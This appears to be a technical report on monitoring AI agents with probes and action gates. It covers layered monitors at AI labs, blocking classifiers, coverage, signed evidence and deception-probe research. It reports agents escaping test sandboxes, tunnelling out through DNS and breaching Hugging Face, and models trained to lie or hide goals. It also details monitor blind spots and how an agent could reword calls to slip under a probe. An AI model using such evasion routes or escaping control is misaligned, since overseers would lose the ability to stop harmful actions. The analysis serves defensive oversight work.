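An audit can miss problems when it covers only a sample of the traffic. Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, so a single bad session had a 1 in 500 chance of being included. Diario TI reports that this traffic included the cyberattack tests in which Claude models reached real systems.

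The last arrangement in the table gives the agent a tool that returns its own probe score. This could help an agent like the one at PocketOS, which misread its task. If it had seen a high score for destructive action, it might have stopped to ask. But the tool can't satisfy an operating condition, because the agent can choose not to use it. An agent that wanted to make a forbidden payment could even use the tool to test wordings until one scored low. An operator who offers such a tool should still have the gate score the final call separately.

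### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The first checks use little compute, and later layers use more on fewer cases. In August, OpenAI had put its monitoring overhead at about 20%.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. The system also passes on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag because, according to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

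At layer 1, a language model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. At layer 2, an investigative agent can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and another for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before the system decides whether to alert a person.

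NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most sensitive work, reinforcement-learning runs for frontier models and internal Codex traffic, skips the layer 0 probes and goes straight to the language-model reviewer. This is a change from the system OpenAI described in August, which began with activation classifiers at every token. It probably makes the monitoring stricter, since the reviewer reads all of this traffic instead of only what a probe flags. But a rule requiring a probe reading for each action in these runs would have no layer 0 reading to use.

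The reviewer also runs too late to block actions. For frontier training runs and internal Codex use, it checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its context. An agent can make many tool calls in one turn, all of which will have run before the end-of-turn check. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The checks are asynchronous, so training continues while they run.

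When alerts to staff are switched on, the most urgent usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can go out at any hour. Alerts about other work arrive during office hours. Alerts about internal Codex traffic are switched off because there are too many false alarms to keep them on around the clock. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, according to NDTV Profit, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

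An incident at OpenAI in September tested these response times in practice. A model in a training run was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but it used DNS queries to reach an outside chatbot. DNS looks up the addresses of websites by name, and a program can hide a message in the name it asks about. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Today, this allowed the team to investigate while the training run was still under way.

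This was a good result for an alert, but the model had already reached the chatbot. With a precondition, the gate would have held the first query until a monitor had scored it. The incident doesn't show whether a probe would have flagged a DNS query.

OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after the breach while it strengthened its containment. The Insider reports that OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet when training resumed on 1 October. If the new barrier holds, it prevents another breach by the same route without relying on a monitor.

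OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists "blocking safeguards", which stop an action, separately from monitoring. The monitor that OpenAI runs on customers' use of Astra has features of both, since it checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be able to review the action, while a task run through OpenAI's programming interface just stops. OpenAI says the aim is to "detect and rapidly contain" misalignment, which could still allow the first wrong action to run. The monitor also covers tool requests made through the Responses interface but not those made through Chat Completions, another way to reach OpenAI's models.

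### Anthropic's blocking classifier

Anthropic has built something closer to an action gate. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cyberattack tests, after a set-up mistake left them connected to the internet. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

It then deployed a classifier in its own test environments to detect aggressive probing of the environment, attempts to escape from it, and unexpected internet access. The classifier imposes what this report calls a reading condition on each tool call. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

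Anthropic calls this a classifier and doesn't say that it reads activations, so it may well read text. It is evidence that a company can hold tool calls until a monitor has checked them, but not that anyone has done so with a probe. Nothing in the design would prevent using a probe for the check.

The third trigger shows a limit of checking before the action. An agent may discover that it has internet access only when a tool returns a live web page. The classifier can then block the next call, but the call that fetched the page has already run.

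The classifier applies to a small part of what Claude does. Anthropic has added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. At the end of August, some environments had yet to receive an updated version. Anthropic audits most other internal use of agents through offline monitoring. It asks outside organisations that run cyberattack tests on its models to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end the exercise if the model leaves its permitted scope. Such monitoring could limit the damage, but it would not necessarily prevent the first action outside that scope.

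### What a gate can guarantee

Computer scientists had worked out the limits of this kind of enforcement long before there were agents. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that forbid something bad. If σ is a run of the program, a safety property has the form

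σ is acceptable ⇔ every finite beginning of σ is acceptable.

If a run breaks a safety property, such as "no payment goes out without the customer's approval," it does so at a particular step, and no later step can repair the violation. The monitor must halt the program just before the violating step.

"The supplier eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens. An unpaid supplier might still be paid later, so the monitor can't detect a violation at any step. Halting the agent doesn't help either, because then the supplier won't be paid.

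A gate can stop a wrong action but can't produce a right one, because it only allows or blocks the calls that the model proposes. At PocketOS, a gate could have saved the database, but the agent would still have misunderstood its task. If the agent had then proposed ten other wrong solutions, a perfect gate would have blocked all ten, and the work would still be undone.

A refusal can cause harm when it comes halfway through a job. Suppose an agent moves €900 between two accounts with one call to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. If the gate allows the withdrawal but blocks the deposit, the €900 leaves the first account without reaching the second.

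*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can suppress and insert actions as well as halt the program. In a bank transfer, such a monitor could hold back the withdrawal until it had also approved the deposit, then send both. It could also insert a precaution, such as a backup before every deletion, if a person had specified it in advance. Holding calls back works less well for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent often needs the result of one call before it can write the next. For the transfer, a developer would do better to provide a single tool that completes both steps or neither.

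Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor can tell whether the next step breaks the policy, but a probe only estimates this. The gate can still guarantee that no payment runs unless its recorded injection score was below 0.7, because it can check that number, but it can't guarantee that it will block every payment planted by an attacker.

For the harm itself, the guarantee becomes a probability, which gets worse if the agent can keep trying. If the probe misses a share β of harmful calls and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n harmful attempts gets through is

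1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

If the false negative rate is 25% and attempts are independent, one attempt succeeds 25% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 76% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating the same call in the same context will tend to give a similar score, so a refused call will tend to be refused again, but an agent that rewords its call after each refusal may learn what the probe misses.

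Ending the task at the first flag, as Anthropic's classifier does, prevents further attempts. The first harmful call either gets through or ends the task, so the chance of harm in that task stays at 25%. But false alarms also end harmless tasks. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and a task takes 100 of them, independent errors would end 63% of harmless tasks early. That may be acceptable in a test environment, where a lost run wastes some computing time and an escape could damage someone else's systems. For a company's everyday agents, it would usually make more sense to refuse only the flagged call and have a person take over after a set number of refusals.

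## Testing before release and verification during operation

To estimate a probe's miss rate, an operator has to test it on cases with known answers. Suppose a developer tests the injection probe on 200 tool calls in which an agent was obeying planted instructions, and the probe flags 190 of them. The estimated false negative rate is 5%, though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a probe that misses 1% of harmful calls has about a 5% chance of flagging all 300 in a test of that size (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

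Testing before release estimates how often a probe's readings are right. The estimate holds for one probe, one version of the model and one threshold, on the kinds of call that the developer sampled. It can't show that the same probe is still running six months later. Verification during operation confirms that the model, probe and threshold in use are the tested ones, and that the probe produced a fresh reading for the current action, but it doesn't measure how often such readings are right.

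### When both succeed and the reading is wrong

Suppose all 200 test calls came from agents that had read English emails. A company then installs the same model and probe, and its agent opens an invoice in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to pay €900 into a new account. The agent follows the instruction, and the probe scores the payment at 0.12. The gate confirms that the versions match and that the score belongs to this call, so it allows the payment.

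The test was run honestly and the records are accurate, but they were misinterpreted. The probe may perform worse on invoices than on emails, and a test on emails couldn't show that. Even if it doesn't, the company should expect it to miss about one planted payment in 20.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a similar failure at a Vietnamese bank. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screens new customers for money laundering in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese ones. A simulation found the fault. A check that the agent was running with its installed settings would have missed it, because the fault was in those settings.

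Tests can also miss many of the requirements they are meant to cover. Tuan and Sanyal generated test scenarios from formal descriptions of each industry's rules and checked them against 125 regulatory requirements. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for the common approach of inventing user personas. Their method's lead over simply prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

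A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's tests proxies, because nobody can put a model in every possible situation. OpenAI was surprised to find that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is meant to measure, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models but less useful for predicting an exact rate. A probe's measured error rate could be off for the same reason, if the model's activations change when it recognises a test.

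### Evidence that a monitor ran

A gate can take a reading directly from the software that runs the probe, but an auditor, customer or regulator usually has to judge later, from evidence, whether the probe ran. There are seven kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main cost | Whom one must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The company intends to run the monitor | Staff time | Everyone who builds and runs the system |
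| Configuration file | Which settings the operator prepared | Almost nothing | The operator, and the software that loads the file |
| Logs | What the software recorded for each call | Storage, and protection of private data | Anyone who can write to the log |
| Known test inputs | The live system flagged these inputs at these times | Regular test traffic and a safe place to send it | Whoever routes the test traffic |
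| Signed records | The holder of a key vouched for these versions and this reading | Keeping the key safe | The holder of the key |
| Hardware attestation | Software with a known hash produced the reading | Special hardware and inspection of the code | The chip maker and the inspectors |
| Cryptographic proof | This model and probe give this score on this input | Far more computation than running the model | The cryptography, and whoever supplied the input |

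An ordinary log is weak evidence because an administrator can edit it. A hash chain makes an edit easier to detect. The hash of each entry includes the hash of the one before,

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

so a change to the score for payment 40 alters every later hash. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, recommends hash chains as a way to make tampering evident without a trusted third party. That is too optimistic. Someone who holds the whole log can change payment 40 and recompute the rest of the chain, so an outsider has to have kept one of the original hashes for comparison. Outside records also help to find missing entries. If the bank processed 1,000 payments from the agent and the log has readings for 990, ten payments went out without one.

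Known test inputs are the only item in the table that checks whether the live probe still detects anything. Before release, the probe scored a fixed conversation containing a planted instruction at 0.93. The operator replays that conversation with the payment tool connected to a dummy account. If the same model and probe are running, the score should again be 0.93, give or take rounding. One input will reveal a probe that has stopped working completely, but finding an intermittent fault takes more. If the probe fails at random on 10% of calls, 30 inputs give about a 96% chance of finding the fault, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. Some inputs should be harmless, to catch a probe stuck at a high score. The operator also has to send the inputs by the same route as real traffic. Even then, they show only that the monitor worked at the time of the test, so they can't replace a reading for each action.

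To make a signed record, the software that runs the probe applies a secret key to a bundle of facts:

record = Sign(h ‖ H(model) ‖ H(probe) ‖ threshold ‖ score ‖ status ‖ time).

Here h is the hash of the tool call, and H(model) and H(probe) are hashes of the model's and probe's weights. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. If an engineer retrains the probe, its hash will differ from the approved one and the gate can refuse its readings. However, an operator who holds the secret key can sign a score that no probe computed.

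For testing before release, Tuan and Sanyal propose a Trust Certificate, a signed document that ties one version of an agent to its test results and a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected. More independent agents have to pass more scenarios at a higher pass mark. For a rule about probes, the certificate would also need to identify the probe and its threshold, because changing either one makes the measured error rates out of date.

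Hardware attestation removes the signing key from the operator's control. Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't ordinarily read or change. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The protected software then creates its own key for signing readings, and the attestation includes the public half of that key. This lets an outsider trace each reading to software with a known hash.

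The hash is only useful if someone has inspected the code it was computed from. That code must also hash the model and the probe when it loads them, because the processor may have hashed only the program. A large model runs on many processors, and all of them need this protection. Researchers have broken into protected areas before, and a flaw in the chip could undermine every record that depends on it.

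A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It can then prove that those weights, applied to a given input, produce a given output, and a customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. Producing a proof takes so much computation that it is hard to do before every tool call of a large model.

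A proof doesn't cover a probe unless the developer includes the probe in the computation. If the proof covers only the text the model produced, it establishes nothing about the score, which comes from activations that never appear in the text. A proof for the probe has to establish two things together:

a = the activation of model M at layer L on input x, and score = σ(w·a + b),

where M, w and b all match published commitments. This should add little work, because a proof about the model's output has to account for its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds one weighted sum and the function σ. Rounding is a minor complication. Such proofs usually work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's weights and activations, which could tip a score of 0.699 over a threshold of 0.7.

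The same point applies to attestation. An attested model server establishes nothing about a probe that runs on a separate, unattested machine.

Even the strongest proof would have confirmed the score of 0.12 for the attacker's invoice, because the probe did compute that score. A proof also can't establish by itself that x was the conversation the agent had, so the gate has to match the input, the score and the tool call to one another, as it would with a signed record.

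### How much of the traffic is monitored

Coverage is the share of actions requiring monitoring that are actually monitored. It has to be measured separately because evidence about one payment can't show how many others went out without a reading.

Outside reviewers of OpenAI's internal monitoring estimated that about 75% to 94% of traffic from agents running GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Diario TI reports that they also estimated that about a tenth of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed.

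Low coverage limits what even a good probe can do. If a system monitors a share c of harmful actions and misses a share β of those, it catches

c(1 − β)

of the total. With β at 5%, the system catches about 71% of harmful actions at 75% coverage and about 89% at 94%. Going from 75% to 94% coverage therefore helps far more than perfecting the probe would, since a probe with no misses at all would still catch only 75% at the lower figure. These numbers assume that harmful actions are as common in the unmonitored traffic as in the rest.

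Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its own agents proposes measuring monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect problems, and response time, according to Diario TI (2026). Anthropic says that most of its high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but doesn't publish percentages.

The coverage percentage also depends on what the company counts. If 99 monitored sessions have one action each and one unmonitored session has 900, coverage is 99% by session but about 10% by action. For a rule about actions, the company needs to count actions. If the rule is fail-closed and the gate sits on every route to the tool, an action without a reading shouldn't run, so gaps in monitoring appear as refusals.

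### When the deployer can't see the activations

A business that lets an agent pay its suppliers loses the money if a payment goes wrong, so it has good reason to want evidence that a probe checked the payment. But if the business rents a closed model, the provider holds the activations, and the business sees only the model's text and tool calls and the logs the business keeps itself.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes the alerts that OpenAI can send customers when its monitor flags a problem. An alert contains only an identifier, which the customer's software uses to look up the request that caused the alert and sometimes a category of concern. The category may be missing if, for instance, the customer has an agreement that OpenAI won't retain its data. The customer doesn't receive a transcript or a full investigation report.

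Such alerts can't satisfy an operating condition. If the business receives no alert about a €900 payment, the monitor may have checked the payment and found nothing wrong, or may never have checked it. OpenAI warns that its alerts "do not provide a complete audit history". For some monitored requests, OpenAI can send an alert but won't stop the conversation automatically.

An alert also doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. The record has a field for whether OpenAI paused the request, but a value of "true" means only that OpenAI registered a block. The customer still has to check its own records to find out whether the agent continued. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

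A provider could close much of this gap by sending a signed receipt with every tool call. The receipt would contain the hash of the call, the versions of the model and probe, and whether the score was acceptable. The customer's gate could then refuse any payment without a valid receipt. The provider might reasonably withhold the exact score, since an attacker could use it to search for wordings that score low. The customer would still have to trust the provider's signature unless attestation or a cryptographic proof supported it, and would need the test results to judge how reliable an "acceptable" result is.

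The provider, in turn, can read the activations but doesn't know the customer's suppliers or who may approve a payment. Its probe could fail to flag a payment that the customer's accountant would reject at once, so the two sets of checks should be used together.

With an open model, the deployer can run its own probes and keep the readings. *Beyond the Black Box*, for example, uses probes on open models from OpenAI and Google. The deployer then has to test the probes itself, and it needs evidence that will convince its customers or regulators, who can't see the activations.

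### The case for evidence on every action

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post named after the European Union AI Act's article on human oversight, argues that many companies treat oversight as something to arrange before release, and that this doesn't work for agents. For example, an agent may be allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call can pass a safety test by itself, but in sequence they can amount to theft, and nobody can test every sequence an agent might produce. The post concludes that a company needs a recorded decision, with a reason, for each consequential action.

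It also calls for a measure of uncertainty with each risk score. If two actions both have a risk of 0.4, but one has a range of 0.35 to 0.45 and the other a range of 0.15 to 0.85, a cautious operator might send only the second to a person.

In the comments on the post, Remy Wehrung objects that the company should first have to justify giving one agent all three permissions. He calls runtime evidence necessary but insufficient. He also worries that companies will try to prove compliance with monitoring tools they can't inspect. A business that relies on a closed model's probes is in a similar position. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that justification without runtime evidence is "governance-by-affidavit", because nobody outside the company can check its reasons for granting the permissions without a record of how the agent used them.

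Sirkkavaara is right that a test before release can't replace a record of each action, but interpreting that record requires test results. For example, a probe reading of 0.12 is reassuring only because harmful calls rarely scored that low in tests of the probe.

The uncertainty range also depends on tests. One method the post suggests is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to give a guarantee about the next one. Suppose an operator has 99 harmful calls, each with a different probe score, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. A new harmful call from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

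The method works however the scores are distributed, but the new call must come from the same source as the other 99. If those calls involved emails and the new one involves an invoice, the 5% figure is no longer guaranteed.

The post proposes continually updating the calibration as results come in. That would help, but only as fast as the company finds out which approved payments were harmful. A payment to an attacker may look normal until the real supplier complains. Until then, the company has a complete record of the readings but doesn't know their error rate.

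### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cyberattack evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations in which the incident began. This was an operational failure, regardless of how accurate the monitors were. A fail-closed gate that refused any tool call without a monitor reading would have blocked the agents' first call.

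OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system running. Business Today reports that during the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff "time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

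The replay is decent evidence that the new system can recognise this incident, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise the next one. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so the engineers could have made choices that suited the recording, even without meaning to. A prospective test would avoid this by finalising the monitors and thresholds before anyone writes the attacks.

A replay also contains only what the original agents did, whereas in a live run an agent whose work stops halfway might try another approach. Testing probes requires activations, which a transcript doesn't contain, so the tester needs saved activations or has to run the recorded tokens through the same version of the model again. The reported result is an alert time for the whole system, so it doesn't give an error rate for the probes in its first layer.

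It is harder to judge whether staff would have acted on the alert, because a replay can't test that. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May, weeks before the attack, that models were reaching the internet. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The new system sends its alerts to staff who are supposed to respond, which should help.

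One incident also isn't enough to estimate how often the monitors raise false alarms. An alert after 30 minutes is much less valuable if it is one of hundreds that day. A prospective test would mix new attacks with ordinary work and measure the share of attacks caught, the share of harmless work flagged, and the time before a person stepped in.

OpenAI's account of its monitoring system, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, lists other tests: simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two of its other models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the lead came from tuning the instructions for Sol. It gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't use these results to estimate how much the system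 misses.

The September breach, in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot, is better evidence on some of these points. The monitors were already running, nobody had a recording to prepare from, and the alert reached a person, who began a review. It is still a single case, and OpenAI knows about it because the monitors caught it.

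## What a probe reading says about an action

Suppose an agent that handles refunds is about to email a customer, "Your refund went out this morning." The deception probe returns 0.12, well below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate lets the email go. To conclude from this score that the email is honest, the operator needs four premises:

1. The people who labelled the training examples were labelling deception.
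2. The probe learned to detect deception, and not something that tended to accompany it in those examples.
3. When this model deceives someone, its activations reflect the deception at the layer and tokens that the probe reads.
4. What the probe detects there bears on the email that the model is about to send.

A good result on held-out examples only weakly supports any of these, because held-out examples usually share the labels and quirks of the training examples.

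### What the labels mean

Deception is hard to label because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a stick insect whose shape misleads predators, an opossum that plays dead by instinct, and a poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A safety monitor most needs to catch the poker player's kind of deception, but many published examples may be closer to the opossum's. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned a reflex.

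Smith and colleagues point to two other sources of bad labels. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions in a fictional scene. A prompt meant to make a model lie can also change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

A researcher can test a label by changing something that would matter to an agent trying to deceive but not to one producing a habitual response. If the refund agent is hiding a failed payment, it has less reason to lie once it learns that the customer can see the bank record. If it writes the same false email anyway, it may just be repeating a stock phrase.

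Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found this problem in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. They saw little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models of their own and used the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. One of these models translates a user's sentence into French with feminine endings, reasoning that the user is female, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

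Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities did well on lies the models were prompted to tell, with median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues picked models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

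One way round the problem is to label something narrower than deception. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. In their 163,016 training transcripts, the truth is usually clear from the earlier text. If a tool reports that a refund failed and the agent says it went through, a labeller can classify the statement without guessing the agent's motives. Using another language model to check the labels, they estimate that 0.74% are wrong.

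The narrower label doesn't cover misleading truths. "We have processed your refund request" might be true even if the payment failed, so an operator shouldn't expect a probe for knowing falsehoods to flag it. An operator who uses this probe should therefore write "knowing falsehood" in the rule, because "deception" would overstate what the probe detects.

### What the probe learned

If every deceptive training example is about money and every honest one is about cooking, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting money. Several controls can reveal shortcuts like this, but different controls reveal different shortcuts.

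Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for probes that are flexible enough to fit almost anything, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each recurring item, such as a word, a random label that it keeps throughout, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is mostly evidence that the probe can memorise.

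A safety probe can have high selectivity even when it has learned the wrong thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property, but random labels also break the link between money and deception. A probe that detects money would therefore do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, which would make its selectivity high.

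*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to look for test questions that a model saw in training. Besides a control with random labels, it requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets, which would catch the money probe. If counting words separates deceptive from honest transcripts as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it found anything deeper.

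If an agent's harmful steps tend to come late in a task, a probe could also score well just by recognising late steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in a study of reasoning, where success was more common at earlier positions. The researchers trained control probes that could do well only by learning the success rate at each position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another, showing that they had learned more than position.

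A contrastive pair tests the concept more directly, because its two transcripts differ in the concept and as little else as possible. In both, the refund agent writes "Your refund went out this morning", but an earlier tool result reads "payment completed" in one and "payment failed" in the other. A probe for refunds would give both emails about the same score, while a probe for knowing falsehoods should score the second much higher. A probe for the word "failed" would also score the second higher, so the tester needs more pairs, including one with an honest email after a tool result such as "first attempt failed, second completed".

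Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test that rules out wording as the explanation for a probe's reading. They took two models trained to have different hidden goals and had both deny having one of those goals, so the denial was true for one model and a lie for the other. After they removed the reasoning, the transcripts had identical structure. The probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%.

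The probe might have been telling the two models apart instead of detecting the lie. Another test makes this less likely, because it compares lies and honest denials from the same model. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models tested.

### Where and when the probe reads

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If two conversations share their first 500 tokens, the activations over those tokens are the same in both, so no probe can tell the conversations apart there. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi used a pair like this to check emotion probes in a scenario where a model might commit blackmail. The model's states were indistinguishable until the first word that differed.

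Randomness limits what a gate can learn from a reading taken before the model starts to write. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an honest email on one run and a lie on the next. If the agent lies on 30% of runs, even a perfect probe at the end of the prompt can give only a 30% risk of lying. Reading later tokens helps, because they reflect the words the model has already chosen. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* describes a probe that scores every token as a model reasons, and the full series of scores predicted the model's behaviour better than a single reading did.

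A model may also believe something in one setting but not in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe detected the denials to business customers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model still denied the goal, but the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Training had kept the model's behaviour normal for free users, and the researchers suggest that with these users it "believes" it has no hidden goal.

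This is a serious problem for an audit that questions a model in one setting to clear it for all settings. It matters less for an action gate, which reads the model in the same role in which it acts.

A low score can also come from a weak probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, explains that what a probe finds depends on the probe as well as on the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done little better than chance on many of their models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had much more training data, and the larger ones read many tokens across several layers. Their success suggests that much of the information was already in the activations when the earlier probes missed it.

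The probe still seemed to fail on one of the seven models, which underperforms on maths questions asked in English. It detected that model's denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. When the researchers put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. If so, the probe was right to disagree with the label, but nobody could have known that from the low score alone.

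### From the model's state to its action

A customer may write to the refund agent, "Your company lied to me." The agent has to represent lying to understand the complaint, whether or not it is about to lie. A deception probe that fires here has detected the concept in the activations, but its reading doesn't indicate whether the reply will be deceptive.

Fomin and colleagues found that probes on a Llama model identified the area a prompt came from much more reliably than they predicted what the model would do next. The AUROC was 0.999 for the prompt's area and 0.801 for the best probe of the model's next action. That probe's accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. On a Qwen model, a direction in the activations perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original, but its score never crossed the threshold in 342 cases where the model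 continued an unsafe answer that the researchers had started.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by changing the activations while the model runs. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation x by computing

x′ = x − (v·x)v,

or strengthen it by adding a multiple of v. If the agent sends just as many false emails after they remove the "deception" direction, the model probably doesn't rely on that direction to deceive.

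A change in behaviour is harder to interpret, because pushing activations in almost any direction can disturb a model. When Fomin and colleagues compared emotion directions with unrelated ones for cats, weather, sports and geography, the emotion directions' effects looked less specific. An intervention test therefore needs unrelated directions as a control.

Still, a probe can be useful without finding a cause. A thermometer detects a fever without identifying its cause, and a probe that detects a by-product of deception could give a gate reliable warnings for as long as that by-product accompanied deception.

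*Goal-Drift Probes* provides evidence that activations can predict what happens several steps later. The researchers ran a small Qwen agent on simulated household tasks, and their probe predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above after they removed step-number information from the activations. Lies could be much harder to predict three steps ahead, because an agent could settle on a lie just before telling it, whereas an agent that has lost track of its task may stay lost for many steps.

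### Probes for tool use and prompt injection

*Beyond the Black Box*, by two researchers at Barclays, tests probes at the point where an action gate would need them. The researchers took agent transcripts from an NVIDIA dataset and cut each off just before the agent's next step. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, turned them into sparse autoencoder features, and trained two probes on the features. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other whether the tool call will be low, medium or high risk.

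| GPT-OSS 20B, accuracy | Always choosing the commonest answer | Probe on autoencoder features | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | 52% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| How risky is the call? | 88.8% | 90.3% | 94.0% |

Always answering "low" would have scored 88.8% on that test, close to the probe's 90.3%, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. But it would have missed all 69 high-risk calls, and the probe found 49 of them. Plain probes on raw activations were more accurate on both tasks, including on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers prefer the autoencoder because a reviewer can see which features contributed to a score.

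The risk labels are a weak point because the researchers assigned them by matching keywords in tool names, so "sendemail" and "deleteaccount" are labeled high-risk whatever the email or the account. Writing a file is labeled medium-risk, even though overwriting a live settings file could do more damage than most emails. Of two tools for running code, "run-code" is labeled medium-risk and "python_exec" is labeled high-risk.

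An action gate doesn't need a probe to predict these labels, because once the model has written the call, the gate can look up the tool's name in the same list and get the label right every time. A prediction made before then might still help, for example by giving the operator time to start a slower monitor.

The tool-need probe appears to detect whether a task requires a tool, rather than whether the model is about to call one. When the researchers replayed the test tasks, GPT-OSS skipped 34% of the tool calls it should have made. The probe flagged about 75% of these skipped calls, almost the same as the 74% it flagged among all steps that needed a tool. This makes the probe useful for catching omissions, but it would be a mistake to treat its score as the model's plan.

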